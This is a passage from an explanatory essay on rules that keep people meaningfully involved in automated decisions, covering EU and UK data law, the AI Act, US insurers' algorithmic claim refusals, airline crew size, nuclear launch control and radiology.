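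The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

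The judges did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A lender whose staff approve one in ten applicants with low scores might argue that the ruling does not cover it. The remedy is also awkward, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry in the applicant's record but cannot consider a shopkeeper's plan for a second shop or grant the loan.

The second ruling concerned explanations. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, how the agency had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an agency might comply by explaining how different data would have changed the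 outcome. An agency that claims trade secrets must show them to an authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose.

Freddie Mac's old worksheet shows how such an explanation could work. Loan B failed with 17 points when the limit was 15, and all 17 came from the borrower's credit score of 640. The lender could tell the borrower that a somewhat higher score would have been enough. Knowing that the score was decisive, the borrower can check it for errors and knows what to say to a reviewer, although the explanation does not put a person back into the decision.

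Data protection authorities have enforced the right to an explanation. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023, and Hamburg's fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025, both for failing to explain automatic refusals of credit card applications. Fines of that size may not deter nominal review. The lender in the example saves €149,500 a year by having staff spend two seconds on each file instead of ten minutes. With a fine the size of Hamburg's, it would gain from breaking the rule unless its chance of being fined were above 30% a year. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so authorities could deter the lender even if they caught few offenders.

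### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software that assesses borrowers, ranks job applicants or prices health insurance. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

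Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could comply by having someone monitor the system and intervene when necessary. But when software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for police and border authorities.

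The duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, because people who know about the bias can still defer to the machine. The Act's rules on records could be more useful. High-risk systems must log their operation automatically, and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months. If a log shows when a reviewer received and approved a case, an inspector can calculate how long the review took.

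Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its technology laws. The AI part of the package, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards and guidelines companies needed were not ready.

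The amendments mainly changed deadlines and regulators' powers, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They appear to have left the substance of Article 14 unchanged. However, they weakened companies' separate duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which the campaign group Liberties argued erodes human oversight. The damage to high-risk decisions should be limited because Article 26 separately requires competence and training, but that requirement doesn't apply until the same postponed date.

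### The unfinished change to Article 22

The other part of the omnibus, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The proposal would also widen the exception for contracts. At present, a lender whose staff could easily review applications may struggle to show that full automation is "necessary" for the contract. Under the proposal, the lender could automate the decision even if a person could make it.

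EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked for clearer wording. They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle on automated decisions, which the Court of Justice had confirmed, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

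National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, pulled back part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure for Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, again included a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. But its preamble still seemed to allow a company to automate a decision that a human could make. If that survives, it would widen the main exception to the right.

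The Council agreed its final position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, after which the two will negotiate, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A June draft from the Parliament's committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the 2018 text of Article 22 and the rulings on it still apply.

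### How Britain and California define human involvement

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been allowed to make most significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three old exceptions, though tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, have a person intervene and contest the result.

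The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. A British lender can therefore no longer avoid the rules by having an employee click "approve". But it also has less reason to try, because the rules now permit the automation they used to restrict.

California's privacy agency wrote more detailed regulations, which took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, businesses must comply with the rules on using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or housing. These rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business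 must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

The table compares these tests with the four conditions for meaningful review.

| Rule | Time | Information | Competence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Not set | All relevant data | Required | Required |
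| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not set | The system's limits and how to read its output | Required, with training | To override or stop the system |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not set | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| California's privacy regulations | Not set | The output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret the output | Required |

A court could infer a minimum time from the other conditions, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in a second. But it is debatable whether an employee could do so in 30 seconds.

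### Competitiveness as a reason to loosen the rules

Governments that worry about losing business to other countries have a reason to relax these laws, much as firms have a reason to drop review. The May draft of the EU's omnibus says immediate changes are needed "to address the competitiveness challenge of the Union". Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council in October, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* adds that Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness helped drive the Commission's proposal.

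These statements concern the whole package, but for Article 22 the draft gives legal certainty as the reason. The draft also says high digital standards could give companies that meet them a "competitive advantage", so concern for competitiveness can also support a strict rule. Critics in the Parliament doubted the motive. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said the Commission's drafts reproduced proposals from large technology companies "article by article", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*.

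Britain followed a similar path. In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative MPs, which the government had asked to find opportunities for growth after Brexit, recommended abolishing Article 22. It argued that the article made automating routine work costly and impractical because companies also had to maintain a manual process. The Labour government that passed the 2025 Act kept the right to human intervention and presented the whole law as a way to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

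An early draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a manager treats as a key factor. Businesses objected to the cost, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the privacy agency that its rules could threaten the state's lead in technology. The agency then dropped the "substantially facilitates" provision. The final rules therefore don't cover many cases like SCHUFA's, in which a person makes the formal decision but relies heavily on a score.

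### American health insurance

Long before insurers began to use AI, California allowed only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The Cigna doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per refusal were licensed. Patients who sued Cigna in California argue that a computer made decisions that their insurance plans had promised a medical director would make. In March 2025, a judge dismissed part of their case but let other claims continue.

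A second dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it for customers of Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers run the public health insurance of older Americans. For example, nH Predict might estimate that an 80-year-old woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home. If an infection slows her recovery, she may need 30, and somebody has to notice that the estimate is too low.

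According to the news site STAT, managers at the subsidiary that ran nH Predict told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. For an estimate of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. A target this narrow leaves nominal reviewers almost no authority to depart from the algorithm's estimate.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They claimed that nine out of ten appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that it used nH Predict to guide care planning, not to decide what to pay for. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

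Like YouTube's reversals, the 90% figure covers only cases that people appealed. If both of the plaintiffs' figures are right, appeals reversed 18 of every 10,000 refusals, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,982 were mistakes.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are more reliable. The health research organisation KFF found that they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals and won 81.7% of the appeals, reversing about 306,000 decisions. If unappealed refusals were wrong only a quarter as often as appealed ones were reversed, insurers would have wrongly refused another 577,000 requests. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in missing records, so the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with careful review of every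 refusal, although federal rules already required a doctor or another suitable professional to review refusals on medical grounds.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the increase, but the company also changed other procedures in those years and the pandemic had disrupted care, so the figures don't show how much any one program contributed.

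California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Only a competent licensed professional, not software, may now refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. This largely restates the older rule. A more useful provision requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and not rely only on group data. Cigna's program compared a diagnosis with a list, so it would probably fail this test even if a doctor signed each letter.

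Other states word their laws differently. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers from using an automated system to decide a refusal, even in part, and it allows its insurance commissioner to inspect how they use such systems. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal personally, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's law describes the judgment that a nominal reviewer skips, but an inspector still needs evidence that the doctor exercised it.

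These state laws do not cover most of the market. Federal law exempts employer health plans from state insurance rules when the employer pays the medical bills itself, and about two-thirds of Americans with insurance through an employer are in such plans. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, which since 2024 have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare has said that an algorithm's prediction alone cannot justify ending a patient's care.

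It is hard to tell whether reviewers now take longer, because SB 1120 does not require insurers to publish how long reviews last. The public learned about the 1.2 seconds and the 1% target because journalists obtained internal records. A regulator that waits for leaks will miss most cases in which a human reviews the decision in name only.

### Do these laws make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such laws can do harm. He examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by machine, some emphasized officials' freedom to overrule the algorithm, and some required the human contribution to be meaningful. He compared what the policies relied on people to do with research that found people deferring to wrong advice and overriding good advice,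 as the studies in the previous section did.

If people cannot do the job, Green continued, the requirement gives false comfort. A government can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend, because an official supposedly guards against its mistakes. When the algorithm fails, that official takes the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then approve the plan before the agency proceeds.

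One reply to Green is that reviewers serve purposes other than catching errors, as the previous section described. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should state which of these purposes they want and regulate the person and machine as one system. A hospital needs a different employee to explain a refusal kindly than to find faults in the data. This answers Green only in part, since a law that promises protection against errors still has to provide it.

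In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism but proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. For example, they would have to give reasons, and other people would check their work. This could make the overseers more reliable but would require more staff.

The lawsuits suggest that a weak requirement can help people after they are harmed, even if it fails to prevent the harm. Uber's drivers won because the law distinguished a real human decision from a symbolic one, and the patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on promises that clinicians would decide. If no law or contract had called for a human decision, the companies could have automated openly, and the plaintiffs would have had to prove that the algorithm itself was unlawful. Green's concern remains strongest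 where nobody sues, as with the great majority of patients, who never even appeal.

Green's proposal would also shift the burden of proof. At present, a patient has to show that a review was inadequate, usually without access to the insurer's records. Under the proposal, the organisation would have to show in advance that its reviewers catch errors. Green wrote about governments, which rarely face competitors, but the rule could work for insurers if it applied to all of them.

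### What a rule should measure

Rules differ mainly in how cheaply a company can satisfy them without any real review.

| What the rule requires | Cheapest way to comply | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | An employee who clicks "approve" | A name on each decision |
| A competent person | A doctor who clicks "approve" | Licences and training records |
| A minimum time or maximum caseload | A doctor who leaves the file open | Logs and working hours |
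| A minimum rate of overrides | Reversing decisions at random | Override records |
| Catching planted errors | Spotting which cases are fake | Test results |

Limiting caseloads is the easiest improvement. If refusals had to take at least two minutes each on average, a doctor working 160 hours a month could sign at most 4,800, compared with the about 60,000 that one Cigna doctor signed. But reviewers would waste time on simple cases if regulators set the limit too low, and a limit cannot ensure that they pay attention.

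Requiring reviewers to override a fixed share of decisions would be worse than having no rule. If the machine is wrong in only 1% of decisions, a reviewer who has to reverse 5% will reverse some correct ones. Override records are useful only alongside independent audits of the results.

An insurer or its regulator could directly test whether a doctor reads the files by adding fictitious ones with unjustified refusals to the doctor's queue and removing them before any letter goes out. If ten are added, a doctor who normally catches half of such errors has only about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten, so even a short test can expose a doctor who is not reading the files.

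A reviewer who passes may still make decisions worse by reversing correct ones. To find out, the company would have to compare final decisions with and without the reviewer on cases that independent experts have judged. Article 14 requires a maker to design its system for effective oversight but does not expressly require that comparison.

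## Where have rules kept people in charge despite pressure to cut them?

Green wanted organisations to justify using an algorithm before they relied on it. Governments already regulate airliners similarly, since a manufacturer that wants a smaller crew must first show that the smaller crew is safe. People have also kept their roles in nuclear launch decisions and in reading medical scans. A rule explains this only if people stayed after machines could do the job, so judging each case requires checking how good the machines were.

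### How cockpit crews shrank from five to two

Airliner cockpit crews fell from five to three in the 1960s, when radio operators and navigators left, according to an Airbus training executive cited in Werfelman (2018). The third crew member, the flight engineer, monitored the engines, fuel and other systems. That job lasted about two decades longer, partly because a rule protected it.

In 1948 the American regulator required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, although most manufacturers had opposed adding a third crew member. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a requirement that manufacturers show their proposed crew could handle the workload, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). The FAA approved the DC-9 with a crew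 of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, still wanted three people in the 737. In 1970 federal arbitrators granted this at United Airlines for the length of one contract, and three other airlines accepted the same. But another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two, because Aloha flew in good weather and light traffic. Airlines that flew the 737 with three people now had higher costs than those that flew it with two. Frontier's pilots gave up the third seat in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike when their company removed it in 1977 and accepted the loss two years later, which left only United and Western with three-person crews.

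In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed McLucas and two colleagues to settle whether airliners needed a third crew member, under a deal that had averted a pilots' walkout. The union argued that a third person could spot other aircraft and share the work when something went wrong. The airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. United and ALPA had found that the third crew member noticed traffic the pilots missed, while Boeing had compared accidents and found two-person crews safer.

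The task force concluded that two-person crews had a safety record at least as good as that of three-person crews, and that safety did not justify a third crew member. The conclusion was a blow to the union, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

The history of the flight engineer fits the view that people stay only until machines are good enough to replace them. Union contracts kept a third person in the cockpit of some 737s for more than ten years after the FAA had approved the aircraft for two, but the safety rule requiring a third person ended once the evidence no longer supported it.

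### The campaign for one pilot in cruise

Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, Travel Tomorrow reports. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one could sleep elsewhere during the cruise. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns to rest. Under the proposal, some could carry two, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*.

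The main technical obstacle is now handling a failure while the second pilot is asleep, rather than automating a routine flight. An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls, as a photograph in FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows.

EU rules require two pilots on all commercial jets, and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA said it would allow one pilot in cruise only if this were at least as safe as flying with two, and commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess whether it was. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey, interviews and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the concept the researchers tested, one pilot flew alone for up to two and a half hours.

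| What the second pilot does | What happens when that pilot is asleep |
|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulation | Sensors are slower and less accurate, especially when the illness is partial |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | No system can check them all; one pilot in a simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned |
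| Helps at once in an emergency | Drowsiness can impair a pilot for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Takes over when a colleague needs the toilet | The pilot flying must stay strapped in for longer than healthy pilots usually go between visits |

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be especially dangerous. At 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up first.

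Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that such flights would be dangerous, but certification puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The researchers could not judge how well the planned systems would work because the manufacturers had withheld details. In one small experiment, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, though the resting pilot had already returned to the cockpit when the fire started.

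The financial pressure may be weaker than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Airlines would have to pay for new sensors, procedures and training.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA turned to "smart cockpits", which would add technology to help the crew. The pressure to remove a pilot still has not ended, according to ALPA's *RCO update the fight to keep two pilots on the flight deck* (2025). In December 2026 the ITF, a global federation of transport unions, joined the pilots' campaign. Its civil aviation chair, Sara Nelson, called the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" in the federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

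The unions have jobs to protect, and they made similar arguments for keeping the flight engineer. An independent inquiry rejected those arguments in 1981, but the 2025 study supports the unions on keeping the second pilot. ALPA, the American pilots' union, says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it came to accept two-person crews only after rigorous tests had proved them safe.

In a smaller American case, the FAA in September 2026 ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The change affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). A month later, the agency's head supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

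### Why certification removes the advantage of cutting

Suppose a third pilot costs an airline $300 an hour on an 11-hour flight with 300 passengers. That comes to $3,300, or $11 a ticket. An airline that dropped the third pilot while its rivals kept theirs could charge $11 less and take some of their passengers until they did the same. If a rule requires every airline to use three pilots on such a flight, they all charge $11 more and none loses passengers to another by keeping the third pilot.

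Certification sets a minimum crew for an aircraft, whichever airline flies it, so no airline can undercut another by flying with fewer people than the minimum. The Air Line Pilots Association's contracts in the 1970s could not prevent this because each covered only one airline. United was at a disadvantage because it had to pay a third crew member on its 737s while its competitors flew the plane with two.

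The rule is also easy to check. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit but cannot see whether an insurance doctor has thought about a file. And pilots have a reason to use their judgment that few other reviewers share, because their own lives are at risk.

During the cruise, pilots mostly supervise an autopilot, and the crash of Flight 447 showed how badly this can prepare them to take over. But they still exercise substantial judgment. They choose when to divert and how to avoid a storm, and they have the authority to switch the automation off. Airlines also test them regularly in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended.

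Airlines still fly with a second pilot largely because no available system can do everything that pilot does. Under the two-pilot rule, manufacturers must prove that a system can replace the second pilot before an airline may cut the crew. Without the rule, airlines could try smaller crews on passenger flights, and accidents are so rare that many years might pass before anyone knew whether this was safe. The rule is vulnerable because each regulator covers only part of the world. If a large one approved single-pilot cruise, airlines elsewhere would press their own regulators to follow.

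### Why a state might automate a nuclear launch

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that. After the military has detected and confirmed an attack, an American president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them. A government that fears losing its missiles or its leaders before it can order a launch has a reason to let a machine retaliate.

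Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could also make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order retaliation that could destroy the leader's own country. An automatic response leaves less room for that doubt, but a false alarm could then start a war.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved hundreds of missiles, that the warning system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The first of these was his main reason, and it came from outside the data that the system was built to analyse. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the satellites.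 Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war.

Such scepticism is sensible even when the warning system is very good. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 10,000, and the system would certainly detect it but also gives one false alarm a year. Any one alarm then has about a one in 10,000 chance of being real. If better software reduces false alarms to one a century, the chance rises to about 1%, so about 99 of every 100 automatic responses would still be to false alarms.

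*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Other programs could spot a faulty sensor. These tools would have helped Petrov, which is a good reason to use AI to inform people but not to remove them from the decision.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

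The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system for retaliation. The one it put into service in 1985, called Perimeter, kept people in the last step. Former Soviet officers' accounts differ in detail, but it seems to have worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
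3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military command.
4. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decided to retaliate, they fired rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The officers in the bunker had the authority to refuse, but little information to base a refusal on. Perimeter may still have protected human judgment higher up the chain of command. A leader who is sure that the country can retaliate even after a devastating attack has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Submarines that an enemy cannot find have the same effect, because their missiles do not have to be launched before an attack lands.

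Perimeter is also evidence against the rival explanation. Soviet engineers could have automated the final step in the 1980s, however badly, but the government chose to leave it to people even during an intense arms race. Leaders have strong reasons of their own for such a choice, because a malfunction could destroy their country and full automation would take their most important decision out of their hands. A trading firm that automates too early, by contrast, loses only money, and a rival that waits may lose more.

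### What the nuclear promises require

In its 2022 nuclear policy, the American government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues proposed putting almost the same words into law (Congressional Record, 2024). That December Congress passed a narrower text, Section 1638 of the annual defence act, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" (quoted in Center for AI Policy, *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*).

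That text omits the word "informing". Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that AI may be used in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. The law is also weak in form because its title describes it as a "sense of Congress" (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), which normally means an opinion rather than an enforceable duty.

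Carrying out an order is different from judging whether to give it. Two officers in a missile bunker who turn their keys after checking that an order is authentic have performed a positive human action, but their job does not include deciding whether the order is wise. The president makes that judgment and depends on reports from the warning system and staff, much as an officer approving a conventional strike depends on the target file. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis and speed up escalation.

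On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Governments have since done little to turn these commitments into procedures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing consensus that machines must not authorise a launch, but also a lack of agreed definitions and ways to hold anyone to account. It proposes a binding agreement and automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such dangers. In the United States, the Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would bar AI from launch decisions, which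 is a firmer rule than Section 1638.

Outsiders can read these laws and statements and count missiles and submarines, but they cannot see what a warning program recommends, how many minutes a leader would have to question it or whether a launch system has a hidden automatic mode. Perimeter had been in service for more than eight years before it became publicly known in the West in 1993. Biden and Xi's promise is therefore believable mainly because both countries' leaders would want to keep this control anyway.

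A state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might see its interests differently. It could make itself safer by building missiles that survive an attack, which would give its leaders more time to decide, or by automating retaliation, which would let it respond without them. Other countries have good reason to prefer that it build the missiles.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

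In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected AI to do better within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55%, the New York Times reported. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated that in 2024 the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed.

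Licensing has helped keep people in charge of medical diagnosis, because American states generally allow only licensed doctors to diagnose patients. Federal rules also require doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays) to have read at least 960 in the previous two years. This is one of the few rules on human review that require regular practice.

The way Medicare pays for scans may do more to keep radiologists reading them. It pays one fee for taking an image and another for a doctor's interpretation of it. If the second fee is $10 and the radiologist's time costs $8, a hospital that let software read the scan alone would save $8 but lose $10, so it would gain no advantage over its rivals. Payment rules can also spread bad technology. Medicare used to pay extra when a hospital used an older kind of software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Hospitals adopted it widely, although Fenton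 and colleagues reported in 2007 that it had made readings less accurate.

The software's makers also benefit from having a doctor to take the blame for mistakes. Liability may make that doctor defer to the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. Half held the radiologist liable when an AI had also missed the bleeding, but nearly three-quarters did when the AI had spotted it. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who agrees with it.

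Rising demand would have protected many of these jobs without any rule. A study of three Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time spent on images, it would free 18% of the working day, and the same staff could handle about 22% more scans. If the number of scans grew by 4% a year, that capacity would be used up in five years.

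### Scans that no radiologist reads

Regulators have allowed software to work alone on a few tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist. The decision showed that the agency would accept an autonomous diagnosis, though outside radiology. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis, which is most common in countries with few radiologists. A year later ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report on chest X-rays by itself if it finds nothing abnormal.

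A program that clears only normal scans can still leave radiologists with most of the work. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a different program on 1,529 chest X-rays from Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a higher share than the radiologists' original reports had caught. But to miss so few, it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones. A hospital that used it this way would still need radiologists for 92% of the X-rays.

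In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI rated the risk of cancer, and only one radiologist read the images of most women with lower scores. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and the programme found 29% more cancers. Results published in January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings, including those that screening had missed, were no more common than with the usual two readers.

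Software can take over much of the second radiologist's work but not yet the second pilot's, partly because screening is easier to test. A trial can compare screening with and without the software across thousands of cancers within a few years, but pilots collapse in flight so rarely that a similar trial of single-pilot flights would be much harder.

The remaining radiologist may not be a strong check on the AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a supposed AI's ratings, some deliberately wrong. Even the most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the AI was right and only 46% when it was wrong. In an experiment with 180 radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that an AI working alone was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although information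 about the patient's history did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to either a person or the AI than to have them share it.

The explanation that doctors stayed because they were better than software is weakest for simpler tasks. Software was already good enough to clear some normal chest X-rays and replace many second readings, but an American hospital would still have had to pay a doctor to read every scan. Doctors may well have stayed because they were better at handling rare diseases and complicated cases, although AI has improved a lot since most of the studies were done. The Swedish programme gained from using fewer readers partly because it could keep the savings. A hospital that earns a fee for each doctor's interpretation has much less reason to find out how many of those readings it still needs.
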